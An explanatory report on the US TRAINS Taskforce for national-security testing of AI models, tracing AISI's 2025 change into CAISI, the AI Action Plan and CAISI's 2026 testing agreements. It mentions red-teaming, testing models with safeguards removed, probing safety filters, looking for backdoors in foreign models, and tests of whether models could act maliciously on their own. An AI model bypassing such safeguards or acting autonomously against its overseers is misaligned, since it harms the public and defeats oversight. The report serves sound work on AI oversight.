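# What Became of the TRAINS Taskforce after the US AI Safety Institute Was Reorganized

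## What was the TRAINS Taskforce, and what did it lose in early 2025?

The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce is a group of US government agencies that work together to test advanced AI models for national security risks. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a young office in the Commerce Department, chaired the taskforce from the start and announced it on 20 November 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election and two months before he took office. By the end of May 2025, AISI had lost its director, narrowly escaped a mass dismissal and was about to change its name. Reporters followed AISI closely during those months but wrote hardly anything about the taskforce, so we have to infer how it fared largely from what happened to AISI.

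### Why AISI needed other agencies

The Biden administration launched AISI in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. AISI's job was to write guidelines for safe AI and to evaluate new models, which it could access only with the companies' consent. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Dastin reported for Reuters. A third agreement, with Elon Musk's company xAI, also dated from the Biden years but was not announced at the time. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) revealed it in March 2025.

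An office like AISI can measure a model's general skill at chemistry or programming on its own. Judging whether the model brings somebody closer to a weapon is harder, because the tester has to know which steps people usually fail at, whether the details in an answer are right, and whether they are already public. For nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is secret by law, and the Energy Department and its laboratories hold it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs signals intelligence, knows what a serious cyber operation involves. The Department of Homeland Security has information on chemical and biological threats. Test questions based on secrets are themselves secret, so a company also has to get its model onto secure computers for testing.

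Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024), also known as NSM-25, had divided the work this way four weeks before the taskforce appeared. It made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. It assigned unclassified tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to AISI and classified tests to other agencies.

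| Kind of test | Who was to do it | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models acting on their own | AISI | Tests of at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days |
| Classified tests for offensive cyber capability | NSA, through its AI Security Center | A working capability within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security Administration | A capability within 120 days, first evaluations within 180 |
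| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | A joint roadmap within 210 days, an Energy pilot project within 270 |

Agencies that tested AI systems also had to send AISI their results within 30 days of finishing, subject to secrecy rules. Counting from the memorandum's date, the 120-day deadlines fell on 21 February 2025, the 180-day ones fell on 22 April, and the roadmap was due on 22 May, all in months when AISI's future was in doubt.

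### The founding announcement

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* set out a broad field of work. The taskforce was to study what advanced models could do in nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological matters, in cyber operations, against critical infrastructure and in conventional warfare, and the list was left open-ended. Besides AISI in the chair, the founding members came from four departments:

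- Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health (NIH)

The ten laboratories provided much of the taskforce's technical expertise. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, along with Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

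The members promised to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), conduct joint national security risk assessments, and hold joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. Each member was to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. The announcement included no budget, schedule, staff numbers or commitment to publish results. Because the taskforce did not have to report publicly, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is active.

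PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest laboratory, named its two representatives on the taskforce in late December: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for safety experts to evaluate models "before they are deployed", which is more specific than anything in the founding text. So at least one laboratory had assigned people to the work before Trump took office, though it did not say whether they had tested anything yet.

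The taskforce's prospects were in doubt from its launch. Defense One's launch report, *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*, ended by noting that Trump's plan to repeal Biden's executive order on AI left AISI's future uncertain.

### What the taskforce rested on

Congress did not create TRAINS, and no known statute mentions it. Its public basis is the 20 November press release, which presented the taskforce as putting into practice the "whole-of-government approach to AI safety" that NSM-25 had directed. The part of the memorandum that assigns the testing work tells agencies to coordinate with AISI but does not order them to form a taskforce, a form that AISI and its partners chose themselves.

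AISI, which chaired the taskforce, was not much more secure. It did not close when Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, although press accounts often treated it as a product of that order. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for AISI, Robusto explained that the Commerce Department had set up the institute under its own longstanding powers. But the department could also use those powers to close it. A bipartisan bill to give AISI a basis in law had failed in 2024 after Senator Ted Cruz opposed it, and at the end of February 2025 its sponsor, Senator Todd Young, was waiting for the administration's plans before trying again, according to Axios (2025).

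NSM-25 outlasted the executive order by well over a year. It was vulnerable from the first day because, as *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) pointed out, a president can revoke a predecessor's memorandum without asking Congress. Two reviews then applied to it. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025) described an order of 23 January that told Trump's advisers to look for actions taken under Biden's AI order that stood in the way of the new policy. NSM-25 states in its opening lines that it fulfils a section of Biden's order. The national security adviser also had to review all of Biden's national security memoranda by 6 March.

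Whatever those reviews concluded, the memorandum appears to have stayed formally in force until 5 June 2026, the date that EPIC (2026), a privacy group, gives for its replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would make little sense if NSM-25 had already been rescinded. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors, but did not mention testing models for weapons risks. The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use. It is not addressed to the Commerce Department and names neither NIST nor the taskforce, so it does not explicitly dissolve TRAINS, but it does remove the only presidential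 document that the founding announcement had cited.

The taskforce's basis on paper was therefore intact in early 2025. However, Shaw noted that a president could leave such a memorandum standing while informally telling agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it, and such an instruction need not leave a public record.

### Departures and threatened cuts, January to May 2025

The departures began in January, when NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left to run the American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit, and Craig Burkhardt became acting director, Axios (2025) reported. On 30 January, Brookings (2025), the Washington think tank, announced that it had hired Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, starting on 10 March. Tabassi had been named AISI's chief technology officer a year earlier.

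Kelly left on Wednesday 5 February, a year after taking the post. The Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025) quoted a farewell message in which Kelly called AISI's future "bright" and its mission "vital". AISI's staff had not been invited to that month's international AI summit in Paris.

NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five more leaders in 2024: Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, Adam Russell, Mara Campbell, Rob Reich and Mark Latonero. No dated account of any of their departures has surfaced. Kelly and Tabassi are therefore the only documented departures from AISI's leadership in these months, which does not establish that the whole team left with them.

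Two weeks after Kelly left, AISI's staff came under threat. DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting effort, was dismissing probationary employees across the government, who are mostly in their first year or two in a job and are the easiest to fire. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff of its semiconductor programme, CHIPS for America. It described AISI as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported the same day that up to roughly 500 people could be cut and that some had already received verbal notice, but that there was no final decision on the scope. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) put NIST's workforce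 at about 3,400, so the plan would have removed around one in seven employees. AISI stood to lose a much larger share because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

The plan did not go through in that form, and the February stories of a gutted AISI are better read as a failed forecast. On Monday 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices and none of them technical staff, Axios (2025) reported. In its story on the xAI agreement, the outlet wrote that AISI "has so far been spared" and credited pushback from Congress, support in the technology industry and the technical expertise of AISI's staff. Its sources had named three Republican senators, Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, among those resisting. At the end of May, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the institute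 had "narrowly" dodged major cuts.

NIST kept shrinking through early retirement and buyout offers. Its Computer Security Division, which had 95 federal employees in February, lost more than a fifth of them by the spring, including its chief, Matthew Scholl, who left on 30 April. Cybersecurity Dive reported those departures and Trump's proposal to cut $325 million from NIST's $1.2 billion budget. By early 2026 the agency had lost more than 700 jobs, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). These figures are for NIST, AISI's parent agency, and don't indicate the institute's own headcount.

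### Why the chair mattered so much

TRAINS lacked the protection of a statute, which would have kept its duties in place when people left, required someone to fill the chair, and let Congress ask about missing reports. Kelly's departure did not formally leave the chair vacant, since the announcement gave it to AISI as an institution and named no individual. But someone still has to call the meetings, persuade the NSA and the weapons laboratories to lend scarce experts, settle who tests what, and convince a company that it can safely show an unreleased model to half a dozen agencies. Most of that depends on personal authority and trust. If those lapse, members can stop sending people without resigning or voting to disband.

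For several weeks it was also unclear who could have reassured them. Meyer noted that in late February neither AISI nor NIST had a permanent head. Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary that week, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing but had said nothing publicly about the taskforce.

NSM-25 had assigned tests of AI for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, which had its own laboratories and instructions and could carry on without AISI, as the NSA could with classified cyber tests. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, therefore seems to have overstated the nuclear danger when he told Meyer that the cuts would cost the country the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. The agencies did stand to lose their shared forum and their main channel to the developers. Robusto pointed out in January that much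 of the memorandum's guidance relied on work by AISI or with it, so the memorandum's fate depended partly on the institute's.

AISI's own testing seems to have continued. In late February, sources told Axios that the institute was still working on national security issues with frontier models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet around the same time, it mentioned pre-deployment testing with AISI and its British counterpart. Neither account mentions experts from the NSA, the Energy Department laboratories or any other member of the taskforce.

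## What did the June 2025 reorganization and the AI Action Plan do to the taskforce's job?

On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Seven weeks later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the center a long list of tasks. These documents are the best evidence of what the administration wanted from the office that chaired TRAINS, but neither mentions the taskforce. They show which work CAISI still had to do with other agencies, but not whether it did that work through TRAINS. CAISI was still assigned most of what the taskforce had set out to do, and was newly assigned to study foreign AI systems.

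### Lutnick's list of duties

Five days before the announcement, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release kept most of the institute's responsibilities, including international work. By 3 June, the administration had dropped the word "safety" from the name. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had no power to regulate anyone.

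CAISI stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main government contact for testing. Lutnick gave it six duties. Two, helping industry write voluntary security standards and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, have little to do with the taskforce. The other four overlap with the taskforce's founding tasks.

| | TRAINS at its founding, November 2024 | CAISI in Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
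|---|---|---|
| Work with other agencies | New evaluation methods and benchmarks, joint risk assessments, joint red-teaming | Evaluation methods, evaluations and assessments |
| Risks named | Nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological, cyber, critical infrastructure, conventional military | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Concern about adversaries | Their misuse of American AI | Their own AI systems: capabilities, adoption, backdoors, foreign influence |
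| Secrecy | No stated limit | CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" |
| Partners named | Defense (including the NSA), Energy, Homeland Security, NIH | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Intelligence Community |

The first row is the best evidence of continuity. Lutnick told CAISI to work with other agencies to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations and assessments. This is close to what the taskforce's members had committed to in November, but it leaves out benchmarks and red-teaming. However, the statement doesn't require a standing group, so CAISI could also meet a duty to "coordinate" by dealing with each agency separately.

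### What narrowed, and what had been narrow already

Lutnick's statement is poor evidence that TRAINS gave up nuclear work. He did not mention nuclear risks, and he limited CAISI's lead to unclassified work, but NSM-25, archived as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), had already set the same limits for AISI. The taskforce's remit was therefore wider than its chair's from the start. Lutnick was also describing what CAISI itself would lead, and he did not tell the Energy Department to stop anything.

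Lutnick's list omits two subjects that NSM-25 had assigned to AISI. One is "system autonomy", under which AISI was to test whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The other is risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which AISI was to address where appropriate. The taskforce's founding announcement had named neither subject, so their removal mostly affected AISI's other work.

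Lutnick also dropped the word "pre-deployment", which NSM-25 had used to describe AISI's tests. This change could matter more to TRAINS. Under NSM-25, AISI had to share its findings, and any appropriate fixes, with the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer before a model's release. Lutnick asked for evaluations without saying when they should happen. Agencies that first see a model after its release can still prepare for its misuse, but they can no longer get the developer to fix it before release. CAISI could still negotiate early access, because Lutnick also told it to make voluntary agreements with developers.

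He also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" but did not define the term. A strict reading would limit testers to dangers already shown to be real, which would conflict with the purpose of a taskforce that AISI created to study the "emerging" implications of fast-changing technology. The term could also just mean that testers should support their warnings with results. The three risks on Lutnick's list are examples, so other agencies could still have argued for adding more risks.

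### Foreign models and new partners

When NIST announced the taskforce in 2024, it wanted to keep adversaries from misusing American innovation. Two of the six duties Lutnick gave CAISI concern AI that adversaries build themselves. CAISI was to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and look for security flaws, signs of foreign influence, and backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider control a system or change its behavior.

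This is partly a different kind of work. To test an unreleased American model, CAISI needs the developer's cooperation. It can download many foreign models and test them without asking, because their makers publish them. But judging whether a flaw is deliberate, or how far a rival country has advanced, takes intelligence as well as test results. That probably explains why Lutnick named the Intelligence Community, the group of US spy agencies. The NSA belongs to both it and the Defense Department, so at least one founding member of TRAINS was already on both lists.

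Lutnick named the Intelligence Community and OSTP among the agencies CAISI would coordinate with, but he did not call them members of any group. Adding them to the taskforce would fit NIST's expectation that it would take in more agencies over time. Lutnick's list of partners begins with "including", so omitting NIH did not exclude it, and biosecurity stayed among CAISI's subjects. But the AI Action Plan mentions NIH only in a proposal to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, so neither his statement nor the plan confirms that NIH still had a part in testing.

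A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, briefed the agency's advisory committee on the change. The slides (NIST, 2025) repeat that CAISI would stay in NIST and serve as industry's point of contact. They mention cooperation with other parts of the Commerce Department but not with any other department.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House released its plan on 23 July 2025. The introduction carries the names of Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser, David Sacks, and his national security adviser, Marco Rubio. CAISI appears in 17 of the recommended actions, counting one that the White House printed twice. Four of them make up a section on evaluating national security risks in frontier models:

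- CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- CAISI should lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy, together with national security agencies. This covers backdoors and foreign influence, and repeats Lutnick's comparisons of capabilities, adoption and competition almost word for word.
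- Federal agencies should make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers, with NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense and the Intelligence Community as the named examples.
- CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions should build national security evaluations together and keep them up to date. This is the action that appears twice, the second time under biosecurity.

The first action comes close to describing TRAINS, with CAISI as chair, agencies with weapons expertise taking part, and AI companies supplying the models. It also restores the nuclear and radiological risks that Lutnick had left out, and does not repeat the word "unclassified". As written, this gives CAISI a broader lead role than NSM-25 had given AISI. The White House probably didn't mean to take nuclear-risk testing of AI away from the Energy Department, since it asked CAISI to work with the agencies that had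 the expertise and left NSM-25 in force for almost another year. Neither Lutnick's list of risks nor the plan's includes conventional military capabilities, which the taskforce was also supposed to study.

The White House also looked further ahead than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" suggested. It wrote of "novel national security risks in the near future" and wanted the government to understand them as they emerge. It reasoned that because American models lead the field, the dangers found in them are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have. However, it did not ask for testing before release, so in July the timing of tests was still as unsettled as it had been in June.

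Several tasks elsewhere in the plan would also have involved taskforce members. CAISI was to work with the Intelligence Community, the Energy Department, OSTP and the National Security Council to help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It was also to help the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation organize a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses. The White House also wanted CAISI to host meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers would share lessons on building evaluations. Those meetings come closest to a standing forum, but they would be unsuitable for discussing weapons secrets because they would include outside researchers.

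The plan contains no funding for CAISI. Only Congress can appropriate money, but the White House did recommend that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in facilities for trying out AI systems, and it made no similar request for the center. The recruitment priority was the only help with resources it offered CAISI by name, at a time when the administration was proposing a large cut to NIST's budget. The White House separately proposed quick loans of AI specialists between agencies, which could have suited a taskforce that depends on borrowed experts, although it presented them as a way to speed up the government's own use of AI. In May, Axios had written that NIST's resources would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the institute's name. By the end of the summer, CAISI had many more tasks and no promise of money to carry them out.

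### What the silence about TRAINS means

Lutnick's statement doesn't mention the taskforce, but we can infer almost nothing from that, because the statement is about a page long and names none of AISI's existing projects. It omits the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the international network of AI safety institutes that AISI was about to host in San Francisco when it launched TRAINS.

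The Action Plan's omission of TRAINS means a little more, because the plan runs to more than 20 pages and names other existing groups that the White House wanted to use. It proposes a council of the agencies' chief AI officers as the "primary venue" for coordination on adopting AI, and asks the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium to work on measurement. The section on national security evaluations was an obvious place to name TRAINS, but it doesn't mention the taskforce. Perhaps the drafters had never heard of it, or they regarded it as an internal arrangement that CAISI could keep or drop. Either explanation is possible whether the taskforce was working or dormant.

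We should not expect these documents to record a closure either, since the taskforce could lapse without any formal act. The plan tells agencies to revise or repeal "interagency agreements" that needlessly hinder AI development, but outsiders cannot tell whether TRAINS was based on one. It would also be strange for agencies to target voluntary testing, which the plan recommends.

The omission could still have made it harder for TRAINS to borrow staff. A laboratory director deciding whether to lend two scientists could find good reason in the plan to work with CAISI, but no reason to do so through TRAINS.

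### Same institute or new priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that had lobbied for AISI, welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted its president, Brad Carson, calling it the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". ARI added that NIST's evaluation work dated from Trump's first term and that the administration had proposed to maintain funding for AI research. ARI had reason to stress continuity, but reporters without that stake read the statement similarly. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the center's main role to be "more or less the same".

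The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, wrote in *From safety to secure innovation* that CAISI kept some of AISI's core objectives but had moved from safety to security, which he took to mean the technical and operational side of AI without its wider effects on society. He wanted Congress to authorize and fund the center permanently. A month later he was more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. They connected it with OpenAI's proposal in March to remake AISI as a single "front door" to the government. They had also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the coming Action Plan and found that almost 94% of civil society respondents put the public interest,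 responsible AI and safety first, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favored faster development. These figures show what commenters wanted, but have little bearing on what CAISI would test.

Carvão and his coauthors are right about much of AISI's broader work. System autonomy and civil rights disappeared from its list of risks, as did the guidance NSM-25 had requested on the use of AI to harass or impersonate people. The purpose of its international role also changed. AISI had already been working with allied governments, although Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* called the international focus new, but the instruction to resist foreign regulation was new. The fear that long-term safety research would suffer looks weaker in light of the White House's Action Plan, published three weeks after their article. The plan recommended a Defense Department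 research program, with CAISI as a partner, on understanding how AI models work inside, keeping them under control and making them resistant to attack.

For TRAINS, ARI's reading fits better. The taskforce existed to test for weapons and cyber risks, which is the security work that Carvão agreed had survived. But Carson was describing a mission, and he also said lawmakers still needed to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority", which neither Lutnick nor the White House supplied.

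People who followed AI policy liked the Action Plan's section on evaluations. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its support for CAISI's national security testing and urged the administration to keep investing in the center. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also singled out the CAISI evaluations. Bullock's (2025) *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, listed the section first but warned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

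## Did the taskforce keep working between June 2025 and May 2026?

The Action Plan did not say whether CAISI would use TRAINS when it worked with other agencies. By the spring of 2026, NIST had indicated that it would. NIST staff described the taskforce to an advisory committee in March, and in May NIST wrote that the group had grown and gave it a role in new testing agreements with AI companies. However, these statements all come from NIST, which houses the taskforce's chair, and were made within six weeks of each other. No known statement from the previous nine months mentions TRAINS at work.

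### The May 2026 update

On 4 May 2026, NIST updated its web page announcing the taskforce's founding. It added that under CAISI's leadership TRAINS "has continued to expand" and had participants from more than 10 agencies.

This update is the strongest evidence that the taskforce survived the reorganization. NIST knows whether the group exists, and it made the statement publicly, where the NSA or the Energy Department could read it and object. But NIST did not name the newcomers or say when they joined, and it mentioned no meeting or test. The update came one day before NIST announced the testing agreements, so NIST may have just been refreshing its public information for readers who were about to look the taskforce up.

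We also can't easily tell how much TRAINS had grown, because the starting number in the 2024 announcement depends on what we count.

| What we count in the 2024 announcement | Total |
|---|---|
| Departments, including Commerce | 5 |
| Names in the subtitle: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NSA, NIH | 6 |
| AISI, Defense, its AI office, NSA, Energy, Homeland Security, CISA, NIH | 8 |
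| The same eight and the ten national laboratories | 18 |

"More than 10" means the taskforce grew by every count except the last, by which it may have shrunk. Growth is the more natural reading, because contractors run the ten laboratories for the Energy Department and NIST would not normally call them agencies. The growth could be anything from three extra offices to a doubling. It might not include any new departments if NIST had started to separately count offices that it used to count as part of their parent departments.

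A list from five weeks earlier makes the claim harder to interpret. NIST (2026) prepared slides for a 27 March meeting with its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers. The slides list the taskforce's "current members" as CAISI, Homeland Security (including CISA), Energy, the Department of War (the administration's name for Defense), the NSA and NIH. This matches the 2024 membership, except that Defense's AI office and the laboratories are missing. Counting CISA separately, the list has seven members, so at least four more agencies would have had to join by early May to bring the total above 10.

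That could have happened, but there are more ordinary explanations. NIST's staff seem to have assembled the slides partly from old text, because one slide describes a request for public comments on AI agents as "forthcoming" and, a line later, lists about 400 responses to it. The member list may be just as old, with only the Defense Department's name updated. NIST also referred to "members" in March but "participants" in May, and an agency can send an expert to a meeting without joining the taskforce. If the March list was accurate, NIH still belonged to the taskforce, even though Lutnick had left it off his list of partners.

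In the slides, NIST also listed TRAINS under the Action Plan's instruction to build national security evaluations and keep them up to date, although the plan had not mentioned the taskforce. So by March 2026 CAISI was presenting TRAINS as its way of carrying out that instruction.

### The agreements of 5 May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do related research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters for weapons testing, because refusals would keep testers from finding out what somebody who bypassed them could get from the model. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

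The agreements preserved pre-release testing, at least for the companies that signed, though neither Lutnick nor the White House had asked for it in 2025. xAI already had an earlier agreement. NIST also said it had renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Five American developers therefore had agreements on the new terms.

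NIST mentioned TRAINS in one sentence of the announcement, writing that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations and regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. If "may" applies to the whole phrase, NIST was only describing what the agreements allow. If it applies only to taking part in evaluations, then experts from other agencies were already giving regular feedback, and the taskforce was active in May 2026. The second reading seems more likely, because "regularly" is an odd word for something that might never happen. But even regular feedback involves less work than the joint red-teaming and risk assessments that the members promised in 2024, since a weapons scientist can comment on CAISI's results in an afternoon, while building and running a test can take weeks.

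Some coverage gave the taskforce a larger role than NIST had. The newsletter article *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models* called TRAINS a new taskforce and reported that it would evaluate the models itself. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) stated that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST had written only that the agreements support such testing, which doesn't show that any has taken place. The difference matters because Lutnick had limited CAISI's lead to unclassified evaluations, so CAISI would most need the taskforce's other members for classified work.

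The announcement's count of more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, is weak evidence about TRAINS. NIST credited the evaluations to CAISI, did not say how many involved another agency, and gave no starting date. The total probably includes work that AISI did before June 2025, so we cannot use it to measure activity in the eleven months after the name change.

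### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, December 2025 and May 2026, but none of NIST's announcements of them mentions TRAINS. NIST credited other agencies only in the first announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. For that evaluation, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were private benchmarks CAISI had built with academic institutions and "other federal agencies", which NIST did not name.

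Building benchmarks together was one of the taskforce's founding tasks, so this is the closest thing to evidence of TRAINS in CAISI's public results. The evidence is weak because the agencies may not have been members, may have worked with CAISI individually, or may have finished before the reorganization.

The December evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI tested the model on eight benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, and checked how far it repeated Communist Party positions in four languages. NIST credited no other agency. On 1 May 2026, three days before the taskforce's page changed, NIST published its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which put that model about eight months behind the American frontier. NIST credited Arizona State University with the platform behind 285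 hacking challenges, the ARC Prize Foundation with a set of reasoning puzzles and OpenAI with a science benchmark, but mentioned no federal agency.

This silence is weak evidence about whether the taskforce was still working. Most of the work measured general ability, price, popularity and censorship, which CAISI can do without the NSA or a weapons laboratory. The cyber tests come closest to the taskforce's field, but they used hacking exercises that CAISI could run by itself. If Energy Department scientists had tested whether DeepSeek's models could help someone build a weapon, the government would have had good reason not to publish the results.

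### CAISI's work with American companies

CAISI's tests of American models are a better place to look for signs of the taskforce, since they covered more of its subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for cyber, chemical, biological and other capabilities relevant to national security. In July 2025, CAISI specialists also examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. They found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of learning about them.

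Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the filters that block dangerous requests to Claude. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested early versions of the filters before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with different levels of protection, including some with none, and talked with them daily at critical stages.

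These accounts don't depend on NIST's word, and they confirm that CAISI was testing frontier models for security risks in the summer after the reorganization. Anthropic also confirms that CAISI did so before release. Neither company mentions TRAINS or any of its other member agencies, although both thank the British institute by name. NIST shared the credit in the same way two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Members of TRAINS could have helped CAISI interpret the results without meeting the companies, and intelligence agencies often prefer to go unnamed. Still, if the taskforce had been central to this work, we might expect at least NIST to have mentioned it.

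One member, the Energy Department, did work openly with a developer. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the company's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The partnership produced a classifier, a program that flags conversations for possible nuclear misuse, and Anthropic has used it on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* also thanks the department's national laboratories.

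This was the kind of contribution TRAINS hoped to get from the Energy Department, but it doesn't show that the taskforce was active, since the department could work with Anthropic directly. Anthropic suggested that other developers could use the partnership as a blueprint for working with the NNSA. If they did, the department would have less need of a shared forum for its nuclear work.

### Recruitment and money

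NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025 to recruit staff, described cooperation between agencies but did not mention TRAINS, even though the chance to work with the NSA and the weapons laboratories on the taskforce would have appealed to some of the people CAISI wanted to hire. It said the center had close partnerships across the government, including with the intelligence community, and listed coordination between agencies among the center's duties under the Action Plan. Its examples of current work included cyber, chemical and biological evaluations with government experts.

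Two NIST job notices describe similar work. One was for a biologist who would coordinate evaluation methods with other agencies and share findings with them. The other was for a cyber specialist whose duties included briefings for "senior interagency leadership." Both notices use CAISI's name, so they date from after the reorganization. They suggest that other agencies wanted CAISI's results, or at least that CAISI expected them to.

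An active taskforce would need people to do these jobs, but so would a center that dealt with each agency separately, as CAISI sometimes did. By March 2026, CAISI had a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, which was not on that month's list of TRAINS members. NIST said CAISI's role under the memorandum was to support the evaluation of AI products the government was considering buying.

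The funding figures are for CAISI rather than the taskforce. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asking for more money wrote that the previous year's appropriation had included $55 million for NIST's AI research, $10 million of it for CAISI. The Action Plan had not promised CAISI this money. CAISI may not have had all of it by late March, when NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026) record that the agency was still waiting for approval of its spending plan. The taskforce could have been active without a budget line, since its members were to bring their own resources, but CAISI's funding doesn't show that it was.

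### Whether it existed, met and tested anything

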